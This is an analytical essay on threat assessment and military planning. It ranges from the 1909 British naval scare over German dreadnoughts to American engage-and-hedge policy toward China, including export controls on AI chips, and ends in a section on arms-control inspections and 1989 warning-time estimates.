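The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, counting battle cruisers, which were faster but more lightly armored. In the autumn of 1908, reports reached London that Germany was ordering ships early. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* reconstructs from the archives what British officials knew and how they interpreted it.

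For several years British naval attachés had toured German shipyards and the Krupp works at Essen, which made the heavy guns. Guns and their mountings took longer to produce than hulls, so Krupp's capacity limited how fast Germany could build battleships. In July 1908 Captain Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that when Krupp's new workshops opened, Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year. An Admiralty paper had just put Britain's maximum at six a year. Officials did not panic, because they had no evidence that Germany meant to use its full capacity.

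The early orders seemed to be that evidence. In October the attaché in Berlin, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed that Germany had assigned two battleships six months ahead of schedule. Early the next year Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who now worked for the arms firm Vickers, visited Danzig. The Schichau shipyard refused to admit him, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw the beginnings of a large battleship whose contract was not due until April. The Admiralty had earlier wanted an "unprejudiced source" to confirm a report from the manager of another arms firm, which stood to profit from a larger navy. Dawson did not really meet that standard, because Vickers would have profited too.

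By January 1909 the admirals had calculated that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912, and could have 21 if it ordered ships early again the following year. Britain would have 16 unless it built more than the government planned.

| Assumption | German dreadnoughts in spring 1912 |
|---|---|
| Germany keeps to its published timetable | 13 |
| Germany finishes the 1909 ships early | 17 |
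| Germany also starts and finishes the next year's ships early | 21 |
| Number Germany completed | 10 |

The admirals' most likely estimate was 70 percent too high, and their worst case was more than double the true figure. Yet the reports behind these estimates were accurate. At the end of March 1909 Tirpitz admitted to the German parliament that he had promised two contracts early, saying he did so to get a better price. British officials overestimated because they assumed that a ship begun early would be finished early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship, because the navy kept changing designs and a monopoly supplier delivered armor late. The attachés had seen the impressive factories but knew little about these delays.

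London had also received an innocent explanation before the alarm began. Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, later wrote that in August 1908 he had told the Admiralty that German yards were starting ships early to avoid laying off workers during a trade depression. Ten days after meeting Dumas, Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, gave much the same account to Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy. The depression had therefore led to the early shipbuilding that made the German navy look more threatening.

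Seligmann finds that the Admiralty consistently chose the worst interpretation of the news from Germany, probably out of prudence, since Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships in advance. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, thought the important question about the Germans was "what they can do when the need arises", not what they said they had done or intended. There is good evidence that officials believed their own warnings, though the navy benefited from them and some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exploiting the scare to get more money. McKenna had come from the Treasury with a reputation for cutting budgets, and he risked his career by demanding more ships. An internal Admiralty handbook was still recording the early contracts as fact in 1913.

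According to Hansard (1911), McKenna gave his public forecast on March 16, 1909, and corrected it on March 29, when he told Parliament that the German government did not expect to have 13 ships until the end of 1912. That proved exactly right. He later accepted that Germany had promised the contracts early only for financial and labor reasons, and that the larger first payments meant costlier ships, not faster building.

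The correction did not reduce the British program. In March the government had ordered four dreadnoughts and obtained authority to order four more in case Germany reached 17. In July it ordered those as well, giving Britain 20 in 1912, citing new programs in Italy and Austria-Hungary. When a member of Parliament asked in 1911 what had led to the decision, McKenna answered that the matter was too complex for a parliamentary reply (Hansard 1911). A year earlier, when asked whether he still expected 17 German ships in 1912, he had said that 13 were complete or under construction and that he could not date the next four because Germany had not yet ordered them (Hansard 1910). At the usual German pace, those four could not have been ready before 1913.

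A forecast based on Germany's published program was more accurate. According to Hansard, McKenna told Parliament in another answer that he expected Germany to have 21 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in March 1914 if it did not change or speed up its program. Germany reached that number later in 1914. The published law was therefore a fairly good guide at least three years ahead, while the estimate based on suspected early building was badly wrong over about the same period. An assessor could not have known this in advance, because Germany might have changed or evaded the law.

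### Crowe and Sanderson

Spicer's colleague Eyre Crowe had already given the fullest argument for judging Germany by its strength. In *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*, Crowe (1907) offered two theories of German policy. Germany might be seeking mastery of Europe and the seas, or it might want only to expand its trade and influence peacefully, with no settled plan. He noticed a flaw in the first theory. A government secretly planning to destroy British power should have courted Britain until it was ready, but Germany had spent 20 years picking quarrels.

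Crowe thought Britain did not need to choose between the theories, because peaceful expansion could turn into conquest at any stage, and a Germany that became dominant by accident would be as dangerous as one that had planned it. He wrote that England could not "safely run any risks" in this matter. But he did not want Britain to try to stop Germany from building ships, because he thought this would only make Germany more determined. He proposed that Britain build two ships for every one Germany built until Berlin saw that the race was hopeless.

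This argument is weak because hardly any German behavior could count against it. Hostile acts supported the first theory, friendly ones fitted the second, and Crowe considered Germany dangerous under both. He also assumed that the same British response suited both. Building two ships for every German one might deter a conqueror, but it could convince a merely clumsy German government that Britain meant to block Germany's rise.

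Lord Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, replied in February 1907. He had taken part in many of the dealings that Crowe described and remembered them as hard bargaining, with faults on both sides. Germany had been united for only 35 years, had strong neighbors to the east and west, and was often rude when it felt ignored. He suggested that to a foreigner who read British newspapers, the British Empire must look like a giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without making it scream. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that Germany wanted war with Britain, though it might want to improve its chances of winning one.

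Crowe wrote objections in the margins. Sanderson expected sensible German opinion to restrain the government over time, but Crowe replied that he saw no sign of this and that Britain should not base its plans on it. Both men thought Britain should not make concessions without getting something in return. They differed mainly over whether past German conduct showed hostility or bad manners.

Neither of them relied on Anglo-German trade to guarantee peace, and both treated commerce as one of the reasons Germany wanted colonies and influence. Crowe did argue that free trade helped protect Britain, because foreign countries had less to fear from a dominant navy if its owner let them trade freely. But German merchants already had open access to British markets, and Germany was building its fleet anyway. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, called Crowe's memorandum "most valuable" and had it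 sent to the prime minister.

Crowe's argument is still used. An American defense institute quoted his memorandum in the introduction to its 2010 report on AirSea Battle, a concept developed largely in response to China's rise (Epstein, Brobst et al., 2014, *Roundtable Review*).

### Why the race slackened

A 1908 amendment to German law scheduled part of the slowdown in German shipbuilding, providing for four large ships a year until 1911 and only two a year from 1912. Tirpitz hoped to fill the gap, but a 1912 law added just three battleships to the planned fleet.

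Money was one reason he did not get more. Each new class of dreadnought cost more than the last, and the central government had few taxes of its own and had already borrowed heavily. The landowners who dominated German conservatism resisted paying more, and a fight over an inheritance tax helped bring down Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow in 1909. Germany also had land frontiers with France and Russia, and after the Moroccan crisis of 1911 the army reasserted its claim and obtained large increases in 1912 and 1913. Naval spending fell from about half of army spending in 1911 to about a third in 1913.

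Meanwhile Britain had responded much as Crowe had suggested, though not quite on his scale. In the four programs from 1909–10 to 1912–13 it ordered 22 capital ships, not counting those its dominions and colonies paid for, while Germany ordered 14. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, who had opposed the eight ships of 1909 and now ran the Admiralty, announced that Britain would keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany and build two for each one Germany added to its existing program. Early in 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10.

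British shipbuilding therefore probably did more than British trade to persuade Germany to stop. But it worked partly because Germany also had to pay for a large army. Britain would have found it harder to discourage an equally rich rival with no dangerous neighbors.

Business ties helped the British and German governments talk. The German shipowner Albert Ballin and the London banker Sir Ernest Cassel arranged the visit of a British minister, Lord Haldane, to Berlin in February 1912. The talks failed because Germany would not limit its fleet unless Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. Britain refused because neutrality might have left France to face Germany alone. Neither government gave up a military aim to protect trade. Relations improved over the next two years while the Admiralty brought battleships home from the Mediterranean to face the German fleet.

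### Trade as a weapon

Some planners treated commerce as a way to hurt the rival. The historian Nicholas Lambert makes the strongest claim about this in *Planning Armageddon* (2012), which Epstein and colleagues discuss. Many people before 1914 thought modern economies depended on one another too heavily to survive a long war. The writer Norman Angell concluded that war would therefore be irrational, while in Lambert's account the Admiralty saw a chance for Britain to win a war quickly.

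The plan relied on British control of shipping, finance and communications. In a traditional blockade, warships stopped individual cargoes, and officials had to prove who owned each one and where it was going. By 1900 this was extremely difficult, because merchants might sell a cargo several times at sea. If Britain denied Germany the use of British ships, banks and cables, German trade might collapse without a search of every vessel. The financial panic of 1907 suggested that such a shock would spread fast. Britain would suffer too, but unlike Germany, it could keep using the system. The plan had to work quickly, because Germany's industrial strength would matter more the longer a war lasted.

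Lambert argues that senior ministers adopted this strategy in 1912 and authorized the Admiralty to begin parts of it as soon as war broke out. The strategy lasted only a few weeks in August 1914. British bankers and shippers wanted their business back, and neutral countries protested. With congressional elections three months away, American cotton growers, who had borrowed against their crop, could not ship it to Europe. The British government gave way and returned to a more conventional blockade.

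Historians dispute much of this. John Coogan, who has written two responses to the discussion of the book, considers Lambert's evidence and methods too flawed to support his conclusion. The usual view is that Britain's main strategy was to send an army to France, and that the navy had more ordinary plans for a blockade. The nine senior ministers who attended the decisive meeting in 1912 may not all have understood or accepted the strategy as Lambert describes it. Epstein and colleagues include one of Lambert's defenders, who notes that Arthur Marder, the founder of the older interpretation, spent less than a month in the Admiralty's record office and saw only what its staff chose to show him. This is a good reason to recheck Marder's claims, but it does not show that Lambert is right.

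Even on the more cautious view, British planners expected to attack German commerce. Close trade gave them more to attack, and a German planner who knew this had another reason to want a strong fleet. If Lambert is right about August 1914, interdependence restrained Britain only after the war had begun, largely because of the harm to bankers, shippers and neutrals.

### The navy Britain stopped counting

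The Admiralty did not apply Spicer's rule to every country. Since 1889 Britain had aimed to match the next two strongest navies combined, and by about 1908 the United States Navy was, by some counts, the second largest in the world. If planners had looked only at what a rival could do, they should have worried even more about the United States than about Germany. In 1913 the United States produced about four times as much steel as Britain, and Germany little more than twice as much. Instead, Britain withdrew its squadron and garrisons from Canada between 1904 and 1906. In 1909 the Admiralty privately adopted its standard of 60 percent over Germany, three years before Churchill announced it. Officials still knew how many ships the Americans had. Hansard shows that when an MP asked for a forecast for April 1912, McKenna supplied American figures alongside the British and German ones.

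Trade does not explain well why Britain treated the United States and Germany differently. In 1913 Britain bought about £142 million of goods from the United States and sold it £29 million of British goods, a total some 40 percent larger than its trade with Germany. But it sold more of its own products to Germany. Britain needed American grain and cotton, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a quarrel, but a worst-case planner could have seen that dependence as a danger.

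Geography gives a better explanation, though it cannot explain why the policy changed. Germany's main North Sea base was within a day's steaming of the English coast, while an American fleet would have had to cross the Atlantic and fight far from its own ports. This is still a judgment about capability, since a navy's strength depends on where it can fight. But the distance was the same in the 1890s, when Britain still prepared for a possible war with the United States.

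Cost and politics did more than trade to change British policy toward the United States. Lord Selborne, who ran the Admiralty from 1900 to 1905, recognized that the Americans could easily afford a larger navy than Britain's if they chose to build it. Britain could outbuild Germany but had no hope of outbuilding the United States as well, and it could not have held Canada against an American invasion. So it gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border, the Panama Canal and Alaska. By 1904 the two countries had few disputes left, and many British politicians thought war between them almost unthinkable.

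Cost probably forced the choice, while better relations made it tolerable. British officials also drew opposite lessons from similar concessions to the two countries. Crowe compared Germany to a blackmailer who demanded more after each payment, but nobody in power drew the same conclusion about the United States. This was partly because American demands concerned the Western Hemisphere, while a German victory in Europe could have threatened Britain itself. In practice, the Admiralty planned for the worst from Germany, which was nearby and which Britain could afford to match, and trusted the intentions of the United States, a stronger rival that it could not match.

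### Other countries and other wars

One pair of countries cannot show whether trade makes planners less fearful, because without trade the naval race might have started earlier or cost more. The war is also weak evidence that trade failed to lower the threat between Britain and Germany, since it began with a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and Britain entered after Germany invaded Belgium. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue that the most economically integrated powers managed their crises fairly well before 1914, and that the crises that led to war arose among less integrated countries in eastern Europe.

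Statistical studies of many pairs of states over many years disagree about whether trade reduces conflict. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that countries that depended more on trade with each other had fewer military disputes between 1950 and 1985. Katherine Barbieri found that extensive economic ties went with more disputes between 1870 and 1938. The results depend on the period and on how researchers measure dependence. Researchers also have to separate cause from effect, since merchants avoid trading where they expect a war. Later work that allowed for this found that conflict reduced trade but did not find that trade reduced conflict. Oneal, Russett and Håvard Hegre replied with a different model in which trade still promoted peace.

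These studies count disputes and wars and do not examine the assumptions behind military budgets. If they show that trade makes war less likely, planners should assign a lower probability to an attack. That finding would not show that planners ever did so, and British planners before 1914 apparently did not.

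## Combining trade with military precaution: American policy toward China

After the Cold War, American governments made trade part of their strategy toward China, whereas British planners before 1914 had left it out of their estimates of Germany. The American governments welcomed China's growth, hoping that a richer China would have more to lose from war, but kept forces in Asia in case they were wrong. Analysts call this combination of trade and military precaution engage-and-hedge.

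Trade can work against military precaution, because a rival that grows rich through trade can buy more weapons. Suppose the American economy starts at 100 and the rival's at 50, and the United States spends 4 percent of output on defense while the rival spends 2 percent. With trade, the American economy grows by 2.5 percent a year and the rival's by 8 percent. Without it, they grow by 2 and 6 percent. After 20 years of trade, the United States is 10 percent richer than it would have been, but it outspends the rival on defense by only 1.4 to 1 instead of 1.9 to 1. To restore the 1.9 to 1 ratio, the government would have to raise defense spending to 5.3 percent of output, which would still leave the country about 9 percent more for everything else than if it had never traded. On these invented figures, the gains from trade cover the extra defense spending if trade adds at least a tenth of a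 percentage point to annual American growth.

### From Clinton to the "responsible stakeholder"

The Clinton administration assembled the policy in the mid-1990s. Joseph Nye, then an assistant secretary of defense, argued that treating China as an enemy would guarantee that it became one, while treating it as a friend at least left better outcomes possible. His 1995 strategy report nevertheless committed the United States to keeping about 100,000 troops in East Asia. When China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in March 1996, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. Four years later he persuaded Congress to grant China permanent normal trade terms once it joined the World Trade Organization, which it did in December 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Issues* (2018), Washington had previously renewed those terms annually, so it gave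 up a regular chance to threaten China's access to the American market.

In its 2001 review, largely completed before the September 11 attacks, the Department of Defense stated that America's prosperity depended on the prosperity of others and that the country would face no equal military competitor in the near future. But it also warned that "a military competitor with a formidable resource base" might emerge in Asia. The department did not name China in that sentence, but nearly all readers must have understood that it meant China.

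In September 2005 Robert Zoellick, the deputy secretary of state, gave the policy its best-known statement in *Whither China* (Zoellick 2005). He asked China to become a "responsible stakeholder", a country that helps maintain the international system it benefits from. He argued that China was unlike the early Soviet Union because its leaders had decided that their success depended on links with the modern world. But he also said that the United States and others would hedge because they were uncertain how China would use its power. Many countries hoped for a peaceful rise, he said, "but none will bet their future on it". He asked Beijing to explain its defense spending, intentions, doctrine and exercises.

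Trade both reassured and worried Zoellick. He complained of a $162 billion trade deficit, stolen intellectual property and Chinese attempts to lock up energy supplies, and said such conduct made other countries question China's intentions.

The Pentagon's review of February 2006 combined the same two ideas. In a passage reprinted by China Digital Times, it said that China had "the greatest potential to compete militarily with the United States", but that American policy still encouraged China to choose peaceful growth and political liberalization. The review also called for "prudent hedges" in case cooperation failed to prevent a conflict, as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Panda Hedging*. Ryan Henry, a Pentagon official, said the United States wanted to work with China "to manage their growth" (Hess, 2006, *QDR Revolves Around Terror, Chinese Threat*). In *The 2006 Quadrennial Defense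 Review and National Security Strategy*, McDevitt thought the Pentagon had missed a chance to explain its strategy in Asia, and that a first-time reader might think the Pentagon worried only about terrorism, China and its own reorganization.

That year's report to Congress on China's military was less alarming about the present. In it, the Department of Defense (2006) judged that China had only a limited ability to sustain military power at a distance and that its leaders still faced important choices. Through 2011, the department continued to welcome a peaceful and prosperous China in its annual reports while describing the country's new missiles and submarines.

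### What military planners did meanwhile

While American diplomats encouraged China to join international institutions, the military moved forces closer to China. The Navy began basing attack submarines on Guam in 2002 and had three there by 2004. The Air Force began rotating bombers through the island in 2004 and kept them there almost continuously until 2020. In its 2006 review, the Pentagon planned to put 60 percent of its submarines in the Pacific, return to building two attack submarines a year by 2012, and field a new long-range bomber by 2018. DefenceTalk reported that it also wanted to sustain forces over long distances and strengthen its Asian partners.

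These plans suited a war over Taiwan. Only forces already nearby, or able to arrive quickly, could affect its first days, and long-range bombers could fly from bases that fewer Chinese missiles could reach. The Pentagon had no reason to buy more attack submarines for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In September 2009 the Navy and the Air Force agreed to develop Air-Sea Battle, a concept for fighting an enemy that used missiles, aircraft and submarines to keep American forces at a distance. American forces would disrupt the networks that found targets for the enemy's missiles, destroy the launchers, and shoot down any missiles still fired. Officials said that they had no particular country in mind, but China was the leading builder of such weapons. Critics objected that strikes on radars and launchers in mainland China could lead to nuclear war. T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, instead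 proposed a distant blockade of China's seaborne trade, which the American policy of engagement had encouraged.

American military precautions fell well short of what a worst-case assessment would have required. In 2009 Robert Gates, the defense secretary, capped the F-22 fighter force at 187 aircraft and said that China would have no fighters of the same generation by 2020. China's J-20 first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017. Gates also halted work on a new bomber, and its eventual replacement, the B-21, did not fly until 2023. He made these decisions because he wanted money for the wars the country was already fighting and thought its lead over China was safe, not because of trade.

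Others thought the Pentagon exaggerated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Military Power* complained that the 2006 report treated some weapons as ominous even though the United States had deployed such weapons for decades, and contrasted China's handful of nuclear-powered attack submarines with 30 American ones. It also mentioned a projection that China's defense budget might equal half of the American one in 20 years. That projection was fairly close, since the Pentagon's estimate of Chinese spending in 2024 was roughly 36 to 45 percent of its own budget.

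### Trade and budgets compared

American goods trade with China rose from $20 billion in 1990 to $116 billion in 2000. Most trade figures below for later years come from two reports, *China-U.S. Trade Issues* and the Congressional Research Service's *What's the Difference?* (2019). The 2017 figure is a projection, and the 2024 figure is calculated from the changes given in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026). The budgets are those Beijing announced, converted to dollars at the exchange rates of the time.

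| Year | US–China goods trade ($ billion) | China's announced defense budget ($ billion) | What American officials said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 122 | 17 | A strong competitor may emerge in Asia |
| 2005 | 287 | 30 | China should become a responsible stakeholder |
| 2011 | 504 | 92 | The United States welcomes a prosperous China |
| 2017 | 633 | 151 | China is a strategic competitor |
| 2024 | 582 | 231 | China is the "pacing challenge" |

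The two governments count trade differently. For 2001, China reported only $80 billion. But both sets of figures show rapid growth.

China's announced defense budget kept rising whether its trade with the United States grew or shrank. From 2001 to 2017, trade grew fivefold and the budget ninefold. Over the next seven years, trade fell by 8 percent while the budget rose by half. In 2025, trade fell another 29 percent, to $415 billion, and China announced a further budget increase of 7.2 percent.

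China's announced military budget was about 1.3 percent of its economic output in 2001 and about 1.2 percent in 2024. Actual spending was higher in both years, but by the official figures the armed forces grew because the economy did, not because China's leaders gave them a larger share of it. This might mildly reassure a planner who judges a rival by its intentions, but not one who judges by capability, because a constant share of a much larger economy buys many more ships.

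Prosperity changed American military planning for China much less than it changed the public language about China. The Pentagon was preparing for a possible war over Taiwan before China joined the World Trade Organization, and it strengthened those preparations while trade was growing fastest. Its plans still fell short of the worst case, mainly because it was fighting other wars and trusted its technological lead. Trade may have helped political leaders accept the risk of planning for less than the worst case, but it is not among the known reasons for the main decisions.

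The language changed sharply in December 2017, when President Trump's National Security Strategy rejected the assumption that trade and membership of international institutions would make rivals benign. The National Defense Strategy of January 2018 made competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's first priority, ahead of terrorism. By then the submarines had been on Guam for 15 years, and economic policy changed most. Officials had seen trade as a reason for hope but now saw it as a source of Chinese strength, and the administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods later in 2018.

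### Whether engagement failed

Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on Asia policy under President Obama, criticized both engagement and the military hedge in *The China Reckoning* (2018). They argued that trade and diplomacy had not opened China's politics or economy as Americans had hoped, and that American military power had not stopped Beijing from trying to replace parts of the American-led order.

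Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, replied in 2019 that such critics had misstated the purpose of engagement. In his view, it was mainly meant to bring China into international institutions and persuade it to follow their rules, which it often did. Making China a democracy was at most a secondary aim. Both sides can quote Zoellick's speech. He said that closed politics could not last in China because richer citizens would want a greater say, and he spoke of working for "the democratic China of tomorrow". But he also said that the United States could cooperate with China as it was, and most of his requests concerned matters such as North Korea, nuclear proliferation and trade. Officials openly hoped for democracy but did not make cooperation depend on it.

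Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist who had advised Vice President Dick Cheney, was interested in the policy before it became unpopular. In *What Does It Take for China to Be a "Responsible Stakeholder"?*, he called Zoellick's speech conceptually innovative and said it had reshaped the debate. By 2011 he was urging Washington to strengthen the military half of the policy. In *Getting China Wrong* (2022), he concluded that engagement had been a gamble on political change and had failed because Western governments underestimated the Communist Party's determination to keep power.

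John Mearsheimer's objection applies whatever the party wanted. In 2001 he predicted that a rich China would try to dominate Asia, and he wanted the United States to slow its growth. Twenty years later he wrote that engagement might be the worst strategic blunder any country had made in recent history. In the example of the two economies, he would point to the fall in the military margin from 1.9 to 1.4, while a defender of engagement would point to the extra wealth that could restore it. Defenders can also doubt whether the United States could have kept China poor. Europe and Japan would probably have continued to trade with China, so by refusing to trade, the United States might only have lost its share of the gains.

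Mearsheimer's argument is strongest on how the United States used its gains from trade. It could have spent more on military precautions against China, but defense took a smaller share of American output in 2017 than in 2010, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had absorbed much of the earlier spending.

The two countries have not gone to war, but Washington engaged and hedged at the same time, so nobody can tell whether trade, American forces or something else kept the peace. In a speech published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), Zoellick said that the costs of the tougher policy were mounting without real results. These writers disagree about how China behaved and what Washington should have done, but none of them shows that trade led the Pentagon to expect a weaker or friendlier rival.

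### Wealth and military power in the 2025 report

In the preface to its 2025 China Military Power Report, the Department of War called it "logical" that China's military power would continue to grow as the country became richer and more powerful. This wording is unusually calm because it treats military growth as something to expect of a rich country, not as a sign of hostility. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's annual report on China prioritizes 'deterrence' over 'confrontation'* (2025) contrasted the new tone with that of the previous edition, which had called China a "pacing challenge". The administration's National Security Strategy of November 2025 also did not name China as a competitor. The department still promised to keep American forces ready to fight in the region.

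Later in the report, the department wrote that China's economic growth would slow toward 3 to 4 percent by 2030, which "may constrain future defense budget growth". It added, in a passage on emerging technologies, that Beijing was still directing major resources to military modernization "despite a slowing economy". These statements are compatible because the first concerns future budgets and the second concerns current spending. Together, they give a planner a reason to raise the estimate when China prospers but little reason to lower it when China does not. American forecasters made a similar choice in the 1980s, when they kept their projections of Soviet weapons high although they knew that the Soviet economy was failing.

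Simple projections of China's defense budget partly support the department's caution. The announced budget rose by 5.2 percent after inflation in 2024. At that rate it would grow from $231 billion to about $313 billion in 2030. At 3.5 percent a year it would reach $284 billion, only 9 percent less, and Beijing could close the gap by raising defense spending from 1.2 percent of output to about 1.4 percent. Slower growth therefore makes little difference to planning for 2030. Over 20 years, though, it would leave the budget 28 percent smaller, which should affect the choice of weapons that will still be in service then.

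The department also seems to have exaggerated the slowdown. It compared the forecast with average growth of almost 8 percent over the previous decade. China's official figures put that growth at about 8 percent before adjusting for inflation and about 6 percent after. Economists' forecasts of 3 to 4 percent are usually adjusted for inflation.

### Selling AI chips under controls

Trade in AI chips is harder to combine with military precaution than trade in soybeans or toys, because every chip sold adds directly to China's AI capability. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 to slow China's military modernization. A year later it extended the rules to weaker chips and more countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

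In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Officials had apparently come to fear that a complete ban was speeding up the development of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. If Chinese companies could buy a good but older American chip, they would have less reason to switch to Huawei. The United States would hedge this engagement by keeping its newest chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, out of China.

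The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 set several conditions on H200 shipments to China, listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures that included screening, and the US government collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the country. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. That limit protects American buyers from shortages, but it is unrelated to how many chips the PLA could use.

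Beijing was the first obstacle to sales. In late February 2026, Nvidia had a license for a small number of H200s but no revenue from them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May, Washington had reportedly approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials wanted companies to buy domestic chips and reportedly worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

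Beijing was also hedging by accepting slower progress in AI to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. This weakens the argument for selling China older chips to keep it dependent, because a Chinese planner who assumes the worst about the United States has good reason not to buy many of them.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong alone would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. On November 17 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. It did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

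Trade has affected precautions over AI more directly than it affected the basing of submarines. The Congressional Research Service reports that since the fall of 2025 the administration has delayed some national security measures to make progress toward a trade deal. For example, the Commerce Department postponed for a year a rule that would extend export controls to the foreign affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms. Former officials complained that trading security decisions for commercial concessions broke with past practice. Although these decisions changed what China could buy, there is no public sign that they changed the threat the Pentagon plans its forces to meet.

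Both halves of the policy appeared in one week of November 2026. On November 16 the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to chips. Two days later Xi Jinping met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen and embraced him. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the two governments promised more cooperation on AI, while China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the rule.

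The remote-access rule shows how difficult it is to decide which trade is safe. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a license when a data center anywhere gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. Companies that already provide more have 90 days to obtain a license, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. Yet Washington had been willing to let a single Chinese company buy 75,000 H200s. As a hedge, renting is safer than selling because the United States or the host country can cut off a rented chip in a crisis but cannot take back one already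 in China. However, a renter can still keep any model it has trained.

Trump also suggested that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Selling chips only after a fixed delay would help the United States stay ahead, but China's capabilities would still grow with each generation of chips. The delay may be enough for a planner who cares about the gap between the two countries, but it would not satisfy one who fears a particular capability, such as a model that can break into power grids. China would gain that capability a few years later, and the grids might still be vulnerable.

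## Using inspection and disclosure to narrow the estimate

Trade may give a rival reasons to keep the peace, but inspection can reveal much more about its forces. In the submarine example, suppose the rival lets foreign officers into its shipyard, and they find that one building hall is too poorly equipped to work around the clock. If the yard can launch only three boats a year, the worst case falls from 70 submarines to 60, and a government that plans for the worst needs 20 fewer frigates. Arrangements like this, in which states disclose military facts or let others observe them, are called transparency measures.

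Governments usually judge inspection and disclosure by whether the other side kept the agreement. It is harder to show that planners changed an estimate, a budget or an alert level because of what they learned. Most of the evidence comes from the inspections that Western countries exchanged with the Soviet Union and then Russia.

### What the agreements disclosed

| Agreement | What states disclosed | Doubt it reduced | Known changes |
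|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Exercises of 13,000 troops or more, 42 days ahead, with up to three inspections a year that a state could not refuse | Whether an exercise was cover for an attack | No published estimate credits it |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Numbers and locations of ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, with inspections | Whether either side was hiding or still making them | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles |
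| Vienna Document, 1990 | Yearly data on units, weapons and budgets, with visits to check them | Size and location of peacetime forces | No published estimate credits it |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, 1990 | Tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, aircraft and helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals | Size of the forces available for a surprise attack | Members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons |
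| START, 1991 | Missile locations, test-flight data and inspections of warheads | Missile performance, and whether missiles carried more warheads than declared | Large cuts in long-range nuclear forces |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Photographs from unarmed flights, which all members could obtain | Troop movements, mainly for countries without good satellites | No published estimate credits it |
| New START, 2010 | Data twice a year and up to 18 inspections a year | How many warheads each missile actually carried | Both sides met a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads by 2018 |

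Treaty limits produced the cuts in the last column. Inspection gave each government reason to believe the other was keeping to the limits, but this is not evidence that planners became less suspicious of the remaining forces.

Disclosure sometimes increased suspicion. Before the Soviet Union signed the CFE Treaty, it moved more than 50,000 weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It then declared fewer weapons than American officials had expected, and claimed that three army divisions it had transferred to the navy were exempt. The dispute held up ratification until June 1991, when Moscow agreed to make up for the disputed units and to destroy or convert about 14,500 of the weapons it had moved. An analyst who already distrusted the Soviet army could treat the first declaration as new evidence of deceit.

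### Why American estimates changed in 1989

The best-documented change in a Western estimate of the Soviet threat came in 1989, and inspection played at most a small part. NATO had assumed it would have 10 to 14 days' warning of a major Soviet attack, and only 48 hours in some scenarios, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E. European Events Outrun Intelligence Analysts, Panel Told* (1989). That September, American intelligence agencies raised their estimate to four or five weeks for the most likely form of attack. They expected about two more weeks of warning once the Soviet Union completed Mikhail Gorbachev's announced troop withdrawals. The total of six to seven weeks is close to the "40 to 50 days" in an April 1990 memorandum that World History Commons reproduces. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Unable to Launch Quick Attack, Secret U.S. Study Finds* reported a similar range, 33 to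 44 days, from a study for the secretary of defense.

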